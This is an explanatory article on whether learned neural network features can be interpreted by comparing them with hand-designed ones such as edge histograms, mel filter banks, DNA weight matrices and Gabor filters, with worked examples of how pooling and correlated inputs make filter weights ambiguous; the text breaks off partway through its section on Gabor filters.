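# Whether learned neural network features can be interpreted by comparison with human-designed features

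## What hand-designed, learned and pooled features are

In machine learning, a feature is a property of an input that a system measures to make a decision, such as how strong the vertical edges are in one corner of a photograph or how exposed a king is on a chessboard. For decades, engineers and subject experts chose the features themselves. A neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers called weights, learns its own features during training, and nobody writes down what they mean. One common way to interpret a learned feature is to compare it with one that a person designed for the same task and look for a match. Researchers have tried this in fields as different as speech recognition, genetics and particle physics.

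### A filter at work

The simplest place to look for a learned feature is a filter, a small set of weights that a network slides along its input, giving one number at each position. Take the row 2, 2, 2, 7, 7, 3, which could be the brightness of six neighbouring pixels, and a filter with the two weights −1 and +1. At each position the network multiplies the two numbers under the filter by the two weights and adds the products. Engineers call this sliding operation convolution. For a filter with k weights, the output at position i is

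y(i) = w(1)·x(i) + w(2)·x(i+1) + … + w(k)·x(i+k−1) + b

where b is a constant, the bias, which is zero in this example.

| Numbers under the filter | Arithmetic | Output | After ReLU | Output squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | −2 + 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | −2 + 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 7 | −2 + 7 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 7, 7 | −7 + 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 3 | −7 + 3 | −4 | 0 | 16 |

This filter's output is zero where brightness is constant, positive where it rises and negative where it falls, so the filter is a crude edge detector.

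The network then applies a nonlinearity, a fixed function, to each output separately. Without it, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Squaring is an older alternative, which Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, trace to models of the visual cortex that treat a cell's response as a kind of energy. When a negative output represents a fall in brightness, squaring preserves the strength of the fall but makes it indistinguishable from an equal rise, while ReLU removes it entirely.

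Pooling then summarises the outputs in a window, or over the whole input, by a single number, the pooled response. Over all five positions:

- Max pooling after ReLU gives max(0, 0, 5, 0, 0) = 5.
- Mean pooling after ReLU gives (0 + 0 + 5 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 1.
- Sum-of-squares pooling of the raw outputs gives 0 + 0 + 25 + 0 + 16 = 41.

The nonlinearity has to come before the averaging. Otherwise the rise and the fall nearly cancel, and the mean of the raw outputs is (5 − 4) / 5 = 0.2.

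Pooling makes features less sensitive to position. If the bright patch moves two steps to the left, so that the row reads 2, 7, 7, 3, 3, 3, the raw outputs become 5, 0, −4, 0, 0, but all three pooled numbers stay the same. Pooling also discards information. Later layers receive only the pooled response from that filter in that window, so they cannot recover where the edge was, and different filters can pool to the same number.

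A working network has many filters in each layer, and each layer's filters take the previous layer's pooled outputs as input. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A learned feature may correspond to one filter, one unit (a single number in a layer), or a direction (a weighted mix of many activations).

### Features that people designed

Hadji and Wildes recount that before deep learning, computer vision systems worked in two steps. Hand-designed operations transformed the image into a more convenient form, then a classifier sorted the results into categories. Only the classifier was trained, and its performance depended heavily on the transformation. Other fields had their own hand-designed transformations.

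For images, designers mostly counted edges. The best-known method comes from *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005). A program measures the direction and strength of the brightness change at every pixel and divides the image into small cells. For each cell, it builds a histogram by adding up the edge strength in each band of directions. It then rescales the histograms by the contrast of the surrounding area, so that a person in shade produces roughly the same numbers as a person in sunlight. The researchers tested each stage by experiment and found that fine-scale gradients, narrow direction bands and fairly coarse cells all helped. Their detector separated people from background almost perfectly on the existing MIT pedestrian database, so they assembled a harder collection of more than 1,800 annotated images.

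Speech systems long relied on the mel filter bank. *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* (Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. A program cuts the sound into short slices, computes how much of each frequency a slice contains, and squares the result to get power. It then adds up the power within overlapping triangular bands. The bands follow the mel scale, a scale of perceived pitch, so they are narrow at low frequencies, where human hearing makes fine distinctions, and wide at high ones. Finally, the program takes a logarithm, which compresses the range much as the ear does with loudness.

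In genetics, the corresponding object is the position weight matrix. It describes which short DNA sequences attract a given transcription factor, a protein that binds to DNA and controls gene activity. Biologists line up known binding sites, count how often each letter (A, C, G or T) occurs at each position, and convert the counts to scores. If A is in the first position in 80 of 100 sites, when chance would put it there in 25, an A in that position scores log₂(0.80 / 0.25), or about 1.7. A letter found there in only 5 sites scores log₂(0.05 / 0.25), or about −2.3. The score of a stretch of DNA is the sum of the scores at each position.

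Adding the scores this way assumes that each position contributes independently to binding. *JASPAR 2026* (Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues, 2025) lists this assumption among the method's known limitations. The public JASPAR database holds 2,633 binding profiles in its core collection. Calling these matrices "hand-designed" is a little loose, since their numbers come from experiments, but people chose their form, and JASPAR's curators examined 11,565 candidate profiles by hand for the latest release.

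Chess programs instead needed a single number for how good a position is, to guide the search for a move. Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, used to compute this number from "various chess concepts, handcrafted by experts", according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. Towards Data Science's *Dissecting Stockfish Part 2* lists some of the terms, including king safety, control of space, threats against pieces, and passed pawns, which are pawns that no enemy pawn can stop. Many contributions to the program were small changes to the weights of these terms.

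The hand-designed features for images, speech and DNA have much the same structure as a convolutional network. A position weight matrix slides along a sequence and gives one score per position, so it is a convolutional filter. A mel filter bank picks out frequencies, squares their amplitudes, and sums over each band. Training could therefore set the numbers in these designs without changing their structure, which makes it possible to compare learned and hand-designed features side by side. In chess, the parts of a network do not readily correspond to the terms of the hand-designed evaluation formula.

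### Training in place of design

Training starts from an initialisation, the weights' starting values. These are often random, though engineers sometimes start from a known design. A program then repeatedly gives the network examples with known answers, works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. Nothing in the procedure favours filters that a person would recognise.

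Learned features replaced hand-designed ones in stages. According to *Deep learning for computational biology*, the first successful neural networks in genomics still used hand-designed inputs. One predicted splicing, the cutting and joining of RNA, from more than 1,000 predefined features. Later convolutional networks took the raw DNA letters as input. In audio, Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues (2021), in *LEAF*, built a replacement for the mel filter bank that learns the filtering, pooling and compression together. In chess, Stockfish's developers added a neural evaluation in August 2020, and it took 63% of the points against the handcrafted one in 60,000 fast test games. They removed the handcrafted evaluation entirely in version 16.1.

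The person who writes a king-safety term for a chess engine knows what it measures and why it is there, but a trained weight comes with no such documentation. Comparing learned features with hand-designed ones is appealing because a hand-designed feature has a known meaning, which might carry over to a learned feature that matches it.

A learned feature that matches a hand-designed one may still differ in meaning, because a feature's meaning depends on both what it measures and how the rest of the system uses the measurement. The designer knows that use only for the system he or she built. A filter inside a network could measure edges exactly as the textbook filter does, while later layers use the result for a purpose not covered in the textbook. A missing match is also hard to interpret, because the network may have found something new or may compute the familiar quantity in an unfamiliar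 form.

### Three kinds of comparison

Weight comparison means judging, by eye or with a similarity score, how closely a learned filter's weights resemble those of a hand-designed one. It takes little computation and needs no data. It works best in the first layer, where the weights act directly on pixels, sound samples or DNA letters. *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks* states that each filter of a DNA network can be thought of as a position weight matrix. But *Genomics enters the deep learning era* points out that nothing guarantees that a network detects the biologically important patterns in its first layer, since the information can be spread across all the layers.

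Initialisation can also make this comparison misleading. Designers of learnable audio filters most often start them on the mel scale, as *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn* (2023) notes, and a filter that hardly moves during training will resemble the human design because of its starting point. A resemblance is much stronger evidence of learning when training began from random weights.

In response comparison, researchers run the learned feature and the hand-designed one on the same inputs and check whether the outputs rise and fall together, without comparing the weights. The method works at any depth and can match filters that look different but behave alike. Its weakness is that the result depends on which inputs are chosen. In a collection of holiday photographs, a detector of blue and a detector of sky would agree nearly all the time, and it would take a picture of, say, a blue car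 to tell them apart.

A probe extends response comparison to features that may be spread over many units. It is a simple model that researchers train to predict a human-defined quantity, such as king safety, from a network's activations. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about that quantity, but the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, stresses that probing alone cannot show whether it does. The problem is worse with more powerful probes. Any chess network has to represent in some form where a king stands and which pieces surround it, so a complex enough probe could work out king safety from those facts even if the network never computes it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports this worry about complex probes, and the corresponding belief that a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum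 of the activations, stays closer to what the network uses. This is a reason to prefer linear probes, but it does not prove that the network relies on what they find.

When the quantity is a yes-or-no label, researchers often score a probe or a whole network by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Suppose two positive examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Five of the six positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The measure is useful when positives are rare. *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (Pinto and Paquette, 2025) uses 10,397 records of student activity, of which an expert had labelled 708 as attempts to game the software.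 A program that always answered "no" would be right on 93% of these records but have an AUC of 0.5.

The replacement test is the most demanding of the three comparisons. Researchers replace learned parts with hand-designed ones, or rebuild the whole decision from hand-designed parts, and check whether the behaviour persists. Because this test changes the system, it gives evidence about what the network's behaviour depends on, while the other comparisons only find resemblances. In a loose version from audio research, the same kind of classifier runs behind either fixed or learned filters. Schlüter and Gutenbrunner (2022), in *EfficientLEAF*, found that learned filters did not consistently beat a fixed mel filter bank.

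A hand-designed substitute can match the performance of learned features without doing the same thing. If the later layers are retrained after the swap, they may have adapted to the substitute. Two systems can also reach the same accuracy or AUC while making errors on different examples, so comparing individual decisions is a stricter check. Some tasks also depend little on the choice of filters. Hadji and Wildes describe early experiments in which networks with random, untrained filters gave competitive results at object recognition, as long as they used a suitable type of pooling. When random filters do nearly as well as learned ones, the success of a hand-designed substitute is weak evidence about what the learned filters were doing.

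### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation of a network can convince people and still be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In the paper's example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to distrust it. A full printout of a network's arithmetic, on the other hand, is perfectly faithful, but no one could follow it. Pinto and Paquette therefore ask for explanations that are both faithful and intelligible.

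People already understand human designs such as edge detectors and king safety, so the claim that a certain unit "is" an edge detector sounds plausible whether or not it is true. One safeguard is to ask whether the explanation could have failed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work on methods whose explanations stay the same when the model's weights are randomised, and which therefore explain nothing about the model. A claimed match with a human design can be checked in the same way. If a network with randomised weights matches the design just as well, the match is no evidence of what training produced.

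No single measurement can settle whether an interpretation is faithful, and researchers rely on proxies that make different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes validating these proxies as an open problem, since their results can vary with the task and the model. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. A feature labelled an "edge detector" may behave like one on most photographs but not on the rest, so a claimed match is more informative when it includes a measure of how much of the feature's behaviour it covers, and on which inputs.

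## Why different filters can give the same pooled response

Filters with different weights can have the same pooled response on every input. Swapping one such filter for another doesn't change what later layers receive, so the training error stays the same, and training may end at any of them. A learned filter that looks nothing like the textbook one may therefore produce the same feature after pooling. The type of pooling determines which differences between filters disappear.

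Whether different filters give the same pooled response also depends on how the input's borders are handled. Thoma (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, lists four common treatments: skipping the positions where the filter would overhang, or extending the input with zeros, copies of the nearest value, or a mirror image. The simplest results need full coverage, meaning that enough zeros surround the input for the filter to visit every position where it overlaps the input, even partly.

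### Shifted filters

The filters [1, 2, 0] and [0, 1, 2] hold the same weights one place apart. On the row 3, 1, 4, with full coverage, their outputs are:

- [1, 2, 0]: 0, 6, 5, 9, 4
- [0, 1, 2]: 6, 5, 9, 4, 0

Global max pooling, over the whole input, gives 9 for both filters. Their pooled responses are equal on any other input too. If one filter's weights are another's moved s places to the right, so that w′(j) = w(j − s), then y′(i) = y(i + s). The same outputs occur in different places, and their maximum does not depend on place. Neither does their sum or mean, so no kind of global pooling can distinguish shifted filters.

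Without full coverage, the two filters can have different maxima. On the row 5, 0, 0, 0, both have a maximum of 10 under full coverage. If the network adds only enough zeros to keep the output as long as the input, as is common, the maxima are 10 and 5. With no added zeros, they are 5 and 0.

A fair comparison of weights therefore involves sliding one filter along the other and scoring the best alignment. In DNA networks, the size of the pooling window also affects how recognisable the learned filters are. The max-pooled response still depends on the order of a filter's weights. For example, on the row 1, 5, the filter [1, 2] has a maximum of 11 and its reversal [2, 1] has a maximum of 10.

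### Sums of raw outputs

Summing or averaging the outputs with no nonlinearity in between discards much more. As the filter slides across the whole input, every weight meets every input value exactly once, so

Σ y(i) = (w(1) + … + w(k)) × (x(1) + … + x(n))

and only the total of the weights survives. The filters [1, 2, 3] and [2, 2, 2] both total 6. On the row 1, 4, 2, which totals 7, their outputs are 3, 14, 15, 8, 2 and 2, 10, 14, 12, 4, and both lists sum to 42. One filter is a ramp and the other a flat blur, but no input can separate them after this kind of pooling.

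The weights of the edge detector [−1, +1] sum to zero, so with full coverage its pooled response is zero on every input. On the row 2, 2, 2, 7, 7, 3, its raw outputs had a mean of 0.2 only because the filter did not overhang the ends. Adding the two missing outputs, 2 and −3, brings the sum to zero.

### Sums of squared outputs

Squaring the outputs before summing prevents this cancellation, and the ambiguity that remains is less obvious. It involves the autocorrelation of a sequence, which is the sum of the products of entries a fixed distance, or lag, apart. For the filter [6, 5, 1]:

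- lag 0: 6·6 + 5·5 + 1·1 = 62
- lag 1: 6·5 + 5·1 = 35
- lag 2: 6·1 = 6

To find the pooled response, write each squared output as a double sum over the weights and then sum over positions:

Σᵢ y(i)² = Σₐ Σ_b w(a) w(b) · Σᵢ x(i+a−1) x(i+b−1)

With full coverage, the inner sum over i depends only on the distance between a and b, and it is the input's autocorrelation at that lag. Collecting the pairs of weights by distance gives

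Σᵢ y(i)² = r_w(0) r_x(0) + 2 [ r_w(1) r_x(1) + r_w(2) r_x(2) + … ]

where r_w and r_x are the autocorrelations of the filter and the input. The factor 2 is there because each nonzero lag occurs in both directions. The weights enter only through r_w, so two filters with the same autocorrelation agree on every input.

The filter [3, 7, 2] also has the autocorrelation 62, 35, 6. On the input [1, 1], whose autocorrelation is 2, 1, the formula gives 62·2 + 2·35·1 = 194 for both filters. Direct calculation confirms it:

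| Filter | Outputs on [1, 1] | Sum of squares | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| [6, 5, 1] | 1, 6, 11, 6 | 1 + 36 + 121 + 36 = 194 | 11 |
| [3, 7, 2] | 2, 9, 10, 3 | 4 + 81 + 100 + 9 = 194 | 10 |

One filter falls steadily from left to right and the other peaks in the middle. Shifting, reversing or negating a filter preserves its autocorrelation, but these two filters have the same autocorrelation without being related in any of those ways.

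Different filters with the same autocorrelation can be found by factoring. The filter with weights (6, 5, 1) can be written as the polynomial 6 + 5z + z², which equals (2 + z)(3 + z). Reversing the coefficients of the first factor gives (1 + 2z)(3 + z) = 3 + 7z + 2z², which is the filter (3, 7, 2). The two filters have the same autocorrelation because reversing a factor doesn't change that factor's autocorrelation, and so doesn't change the product's.

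Physicists call this problem phase retrieval, because an X-ray detector records the strength of a wave but not its phase, or timing. *Fourier Phase Retrieval* (Bendory, Beinert and Eldar, 2017) gives the theorem that reversing factors in this way accounts for every ambiguity. A sequence of N numbers can have up to 2^(N−2) versions that differ by more than a trivial change, so a filter with three weights can have up to two and a filter with nine can have up to 128.

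That count includes sequences of complex numbers, but ordinary networks have real weights. Bendory and Edidin (2022), in *Algebraic theory of phase retrieval*, give an example with four sequences of length four, of which only (4.5, 9, 0.5, 1) and (9, 4.5, 1, 0.5) are real. Some filters have no such counterpart. For example, the edge detector [−1, +1] is unique apart from sign and position, because its polynomial's only root is at 1, where reversing the factor just changes its sign.

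The ambiguity is much rarer for image filters, which are two-dimensional, so the one-dimensional result applies most directly to filters for sound and other sequences. Bendory and Edidin explain that almost all polynomials in two or more variables have no factors to reverse, so the autocorrelation determines almost every two-dimensional array up to trivial changes. One exception is a filter that multiplies a horizontal profile by a vertical one, since each profile can change separately. Bendory and Edidin also note that recovery is in general ill-conditioned even in two dimensions, so arrays with nearly equal autocorrelations can still be quite different.

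### The same result in terms of frequency

Any row of numbers is a sum of waves. Its Fourier transform gives the size of each wave and its phase, which is where in its cycle the wave starts. The squared sizes make up the power spectrum, which contains the same information as the autocorrelation. A filter changes the size and phase of each wave in the input. The sum of the squared outputs over all positions depends on the changes in size but not on the changes in phase.

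The filters [6, 5, 1] and [3, 7, 2] pass equal amounts of every frequency and differ only in timing. Both multiply a constant input by 12, the sum of their weights. For an input that alternates between +1 and −1, the multipliers are 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 and 3 − 7 + 2 = −2. For a wave that repeats every four samples, they are the complex numbers 5 + 5i and 1 + 7i, which have the same size, √50, and phases of about 45 and 82 degrees.

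### Sets of filters

Some networks pool squared outputs across several filters as well as across positions. Different sets of filters can then give the same pooled response, even when their individual outputs differ. For example, on the input (3, 4), the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) have outputs 3 and 4, and 9 + 16 = 25. Rotating both filters gives (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which have outputs 5 and 0, and 25 + 0 = 25. The two pairs agree on every input because the sum of squares is the squared length of the list of outputs, which the rotation does not change.

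The best-known example is a pair of edge filters, [1, 0, −1, 0] and [0, 1, 0, −1], whose weights trace one cycle of the same wave, a quarter-cycle apart. Rotating this pair by 45 degrees gives [1, 1, −1, −1]/√2, which responds to a step from bright to dark, and [−1, 1, 1, −1]/√2, which responds to a bright bar. For the pixel values 5, 3, 1, 2, the original filters output 4 and 1, and the rotated filters output 5/√2 and −3/√2. The squared outputs sum to 17 for both pairs.

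Rotating the pair shifts both waves by the same fraction of a cycle. The pooled response therefore measures how strongly a pattern of that width is present, whatever its phase. *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?* (Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit) compares pooling to the complex cells in Hubel and Wiesel's model of the visual cortex, since both tolerate small changes in position and appearance. A researcher who looks for a textbook step filter in such a network could fail to find one, even though the pair together does the same job.

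### Inputs that always agree

Another ambiguity comes from the data and can occur without pooling. If two inputs x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example, then w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)x₁, and only the sum of the two weights matters. The weights (3, 0), (0, 3) and (5, −2) therefore give the same output on every example, but (3, 0) makes x₂ look irrelevant, (0, 3) makes x₁ look irrelevant, and (5, −2) makes the two inputs look as if they have opposite effects.

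Training does not resolve this, because under plain gradient descent equal inputs cause equal changes to their weights, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, which would slowly push the two weights together, but this would be an effect of the penalty and would give no information about the task.

Exact duplicates are rare, but near-duplicates are common. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and in records of behaviour a general pattern may be present whenever a more specific one is. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Brain Decoding* (Kia, 2016) describes this as a well-known problem in brain imaging, where high correlations make maps of a linear classifier's weights hard to interpret. An input on which the near-duplicates differ would reveal the difference between the weights, but a test set drawn from the same source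 as the training data may contain few such inputs.

### Filters and patterns

Even when the data fix the weights completely, a good filter need not look like the thing it detects. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show this with two measurement channels. The first records the signal of interest plus noise, such as a heartbeat, and the second records only the noise:

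x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = noise

The best weights are (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ equals the signal. Half of the total weight falls on a channel that contains no signal, because subtracting that channel cancels the noise in the other one.

A channel with no signal can even get a larger weight than a channel with signal. In Haufe and colleagues' second example, two conditions differ in their average on x₁ but not on x₂, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. Its output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for x₁ alone and 0.04 for x₂ alone. Someone who took large weights as a sign of relevance would choose the wrong channel, and Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon deciding where to cut on that basis.

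Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, which describes how to combine the inputs to extract a signal, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the inputs. A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else, and the weights mix the two jobs. For linear models there is an exact conversion:

A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

Here the columns of W are the filters, the columns of A are the corresponding patterns, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and Σ_ŝ is that of the extracted signals. With a single filter, the pattern is the covariance between the filter's output and each input, up to an overall scale. In the heartbeat example, if signal and noise are unrelated, the output x₁ − x₂ is correlated with x₁ but not with x₂. The pattern is therefore proportional to (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in the first channel.

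Filter and pattern have the same shape when the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. According to Haufe and colleagues, brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated. The pixels of ordinary photographs are correlated too. Converting a filter into a pattern describes whatever signal the filter extracts, so it cannot repair a bad filter. The conversion also does not apply unchanged to the later layers of a nonlinear network.

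A hand-designed feature can be a pattern, such as a picture of an edge, or a filter, such as the weights that best detect edges in real photographs. Comparing a pattern with a filter can produce a false mismatch. Rigamonti and colleagues found evidence of how much input correlations matter in practice. They tested the Leung-Malik filters, a hand-designed set of 48 edge, spot and blur filters, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. With whitening, which removes the linear correlations between pixels, these filters did almost as well as learned filters. Without whitening, they did worse than random filters with whitening.

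### Where the equality is exact

The autocorrelation result is exact for squared outputs summed with full coverage. It is also exact for ℓ2 pooling, which takes the square root of that sum, and for circular convolution, in which the filter wraps around from one end of the input to the other. Rectification breaks it. On the input [1, −1], the filter [6, 5, 1] has outputs 1, 4, 1, −6 and [3, 7, 2] has outputs 2, 5, −4, −3:

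| Pooling | [6, 5, 1] | [3, 7, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw outputs | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of squares | 54 | 54 |
| Sum of absolute values | 12 | 14 |
| ReLU, then sum of squares | 18 | 29 |
| ReLU, then maximum | 4 | 5 |

Some of the agreement remains when responses are averaged over an input and its negative. On the negated input [−1, 1], ReLU keeps the outputs it removed for the original input. The two rectified sums of squares are 36 and 25, so each filter's average is 27. If a dataset contains each input about as often as its negative, the two filters will have similar average responses after ReLU, but not similar responses to individual inputs.

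Small windows also break the equality. Without added zeros, a filter with k weights skips k − 1 positions at each end of a row. The skipped positions make up a large share of a short row, but the share becomes negligible as the row gets longer. *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) proves a related bound for images. It applies to a k-by-k filter f whose squared outputs are summed over an n-by-n region, with the total strength of the input fixed. With circular convolution, a pure wave gives the largest response. Without wrapping or padding, some pure wave comes within 4k³‖f‖²/n of the largest possible response, where ‖f‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

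The bound shrinks as the region grows, but it is loose. The response cannot exceed k²‖f‖², so the bound is uninformative unless the region is more than four times as wide as the filter. Many real networks use smaller pooling regions.

Most modern image networks use ReLU and pool over small windows, so the exact autocorrelation ambiguity rarely applies to them. Shifts, correlated inputs and the difference between filters and patterns affect more networks.

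### What later layers can recover

The formula for squared outputs is symmetric in the filter and the input, so different inputs can also give the same pooled response. For example, the inputs 6, 5, 1 and 3, 7, 2 give the same global sum of squares with any filter. Adding more filters of the same kind or processing the pooled responses further cannot separate them.

Splitting the outputs into smaller windows helps distinguish filters that have the same pooled response. On the input [1, 1], the filter [6, 5, 1] outputs 1, 6, 11, 6 and the filter [3, 7, 2] outputs 2, 9, 10, 3. The sum of squares is 194 for both. Summing the squares over the first two positions and the last two separately gives 37 and 157 for [6, 5, 1], and 85 and 109 for [3, 7, 2], so a later layer that receives both sums can tell the filters apart. Using max pooling alongside the sum of squares would also distinguish them,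 since the maxima are 11 and 10.

Research on phase retrieval suggests that little extra information is needed to resolve such ambiguities. Bendory and colleagues report that knowing the size of a single entry almost always removes the nontrivial ones. They also report that measurements through several masks or shifted windows can remove them. For overlapping windows, Bendory and Edidin cite a proof that about 4N suitably chosen measurements determine a typical signal of N complex numbers, up to one overall phase. The analogy with neural networks is loose because these theorems concern what can be recovered in principle. A later layer may receive enough information to distinguish two inputs and still have learned to respond to both in the same way.

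### Random filters

If pooling removes much of the difference between filters, networks with random filters should sometimes work well, and they do. Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009), in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, trained only the final classifier and left the filters at random values. They used Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 object categories and a background category, with 30 training images for each. Their larger networks had two stages of filtering and pooling:

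| Steps between filtering and the next stage | Random filters | Trained filters |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value, contrast normalisation, average pooling | 62.9% | 65.5% |
| Absolute value, average pooling | 33.7% | 60.5% |
| Average pooling only | 8.8% | 32.0% |

With all the steps in place, training the filters added less than three percentage points. Without rectification, the random network did badly. The researchers attribute this to neighbouring positive and negative outputs cancelling when averaged. The outputs were not strictly linear, because they passed through a mild squashing function before pooling, but the drop in performance is what we would expect from summing raw outputs.

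In a one-stage network from the same experiments, hand-designed Gabor filters (small striped patches that respond to edges) reached 52.3%, random filters 53.3%, and the best trained filters 54.8%. Since random filters scored about as well, the similar scores of Gabor and trained filters are no evidence that training had rediscovered Gabor filters.

The researchers also searched for the input that most strongly activated each pooled unit. For random filters, the best inputs were noisy, faint stripes in a particular direction, much like those for trained filters. Saxe and colleagues explain this for squared outputs. In the circular case, the response is a weighted total of the input's power at each frequency, with the filter's power spectrum as the weights. For a fixed amount of input power, the response is largest when all the power is at the frequency with the largest weight, so the best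 input is a pure wave. The response does not depend on the wave's phase, so it is the same wherever the stripes fall. The proof covers any filter, including a random one, whose strongest frequency is not the constant one. Finding that a unit responds most strongly to stripes is therefore weak evidence that training created an edge detector.

Saxe and colleagues then measured how much of a network's performance came from its structure. They compared random and trained filters in 11 network designs, using greyscale versions of two image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier on raw pixels reached 28.2% accuracy, the best design with random filters reached 53.2%, and the best with trained filters reached 59.5%. Filtering and pooling contributed about 25 percentage points before any filter was trained, and training added about 6. Training improved every design, but many trained networks still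 performed worse than random ones with a better design.

The evidence on large datasets is mixed. On NORB, a collection of photographs of toys, Jarrett and colleagues found that random filters did about as well as trained ones when labelled examples were scarce, but much worse when there were thousands for each category. Saxe and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy on NORB with random filters, which was better than several trained systems but below the best, which reached 97.2%. The number of filters may explain part of the difference, since Saxe and colleagues used 48 and the first stage of Jarrett and colleagues' network had 8.

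Later work supports that explanation and adds another source of ambiguity. *The Power of Linear Combinations* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2023) studied deeper networks in which the ordinary filters are often followed by a 1×1 convolution, a layer that only takes weighted sums of the outputs at each position. Mixing the outputs is equivalent to mixing the filters. For example, half the sum of [1, 1] and [1, −1] is [1, 0], and half their difference is [0, 1]. With enough different random filters, a mixing layer can construct any filter of that size, so the weights of the individual filters need not mean anything.

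Gavrikov and Keuper froze the ordinary filters at random values and trained everything else. On CIFAR-10, networks with a mixing layer after the filters lost under 2 points of accuracy, while networks without one lost at least 16. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, networks with mixing lost 3 to 8 points, and ResNet-18, a standard network without a mixing layer, lost 35. A small network with 128 times as many random filters, followed by mixing, reached 91.89% on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 91.60% of the ordinary trained version. On ImageNet, the expanded random networks did not beat the trained baseline.

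These results do not show that learned filters are unnecessary, because the mixing layers were trained and can combine fixed filters into new ones, which is equivalent to learning filters. Gavrikov and Keuper also found that training the filters directly helps more when the filters are larger. In real networks, normalisation and nonlinear steps often come between the filters and the mixing layer, so the equivalence is only approximate there.

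### What can still be compared

When pooling or mixing makes the weights ambiguous, researchers can often compare a quantity that is the same for all the equivalent filters:

| Situation | Quantity to compare |
|---|---|
| Global max pooling | The weights at the best alignment |
| Sum or mean of raw outputs | The total of the weights |
| Sum of squares, one filter | The autocorrelation or power spectrum |
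| Sum of squares across a set of filters | The matrix WᵀW, where each row of W is a filter |
| A linear mixing layer after the filters | The combined filters after mixing |
| Inputs that always agree | The sum of the weights on those inputs |

The matrix WᵀW works for sets of filters because the squared outputs at one position add up to xᵀWᵀWx, which does not change when the set rotates. For example, WᵀW is the identity matrix for both the pair (1, 0), (0, 1) and the pair (0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, 0.6).

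To learn what a linear filter detects, it is better to compare Haufe and colleagues' pattern than the weights. Computing the pattern requires data as well as the network, and the pattern changes if the data change. A filter trained on indoor photographs could have a different pattern on outdoor ones, even with the same weights.

Comparing filters by their responses avoids much of the difficulty, because filters that always have the same pooled response count as the same feature. The comparison should use the pooled outputs that later layers receive, since raw outputs can differ in ways that don't affect those layers. The inputs need to include cases that distinguish the likely interpretations, such as images with only one of two usually correlated properties. The learned filters also need to be compared with random filters in the same network, because convolution and pooling alone can produce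 much of what looks like a learned preference for edges.

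## Image networks: edge filters and curve detectors

The best-known match between learned and hand-designed features is in the first layer of image networks. After training on photographs, many filters in this layer look like Gabor filters, the striped patches that scored about as well as random filters in Jarrett and colleagues' experiments. Deeper layers are harder to compare with hand-designed features because their inputs are other features instead of pixels. Among deeper features, researchers have most closely examined the curve detectors in a network called InceptionV1.

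### The Gabor formula

A Gabor filter is a wave that fades out with distance from its centre. Its weight at position (x, y), measured from the centre, is

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / (2σ²)) · cos(2πx′/λ + ψ)

The exponential is a Gaussian window, a smooth bump that is highest in the middle, and the cosine makes the stripes. The rotated coordinate x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ measures distance across the stripes, and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ measures distance along them.

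| Parameter | What it sets |
|---|---|
| λ (wavelength) | The width of one light and one dark stripe together, in pixels |
| θ (orientation) | The direction in which the wave varies, at right angles to the stripes |
| ψ (phase) | Where in its cycle the wave is at the filter's centre |
| σ (window width) | How quickly the stripes fade |
| γ (aspect ratio) | The shape of the window; values below 1 stretch it along the stripes |

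With λ = 4 and σ = 2, the weights along a line across the stripes, from x′ = −3 to 3, are:

- ψ = 0: 0, −0.61, 0, 1, 0, −0.61, 0
- ψ = −90°: 0.32, 0, −0.88, 0, 0.88, 0, −0.32

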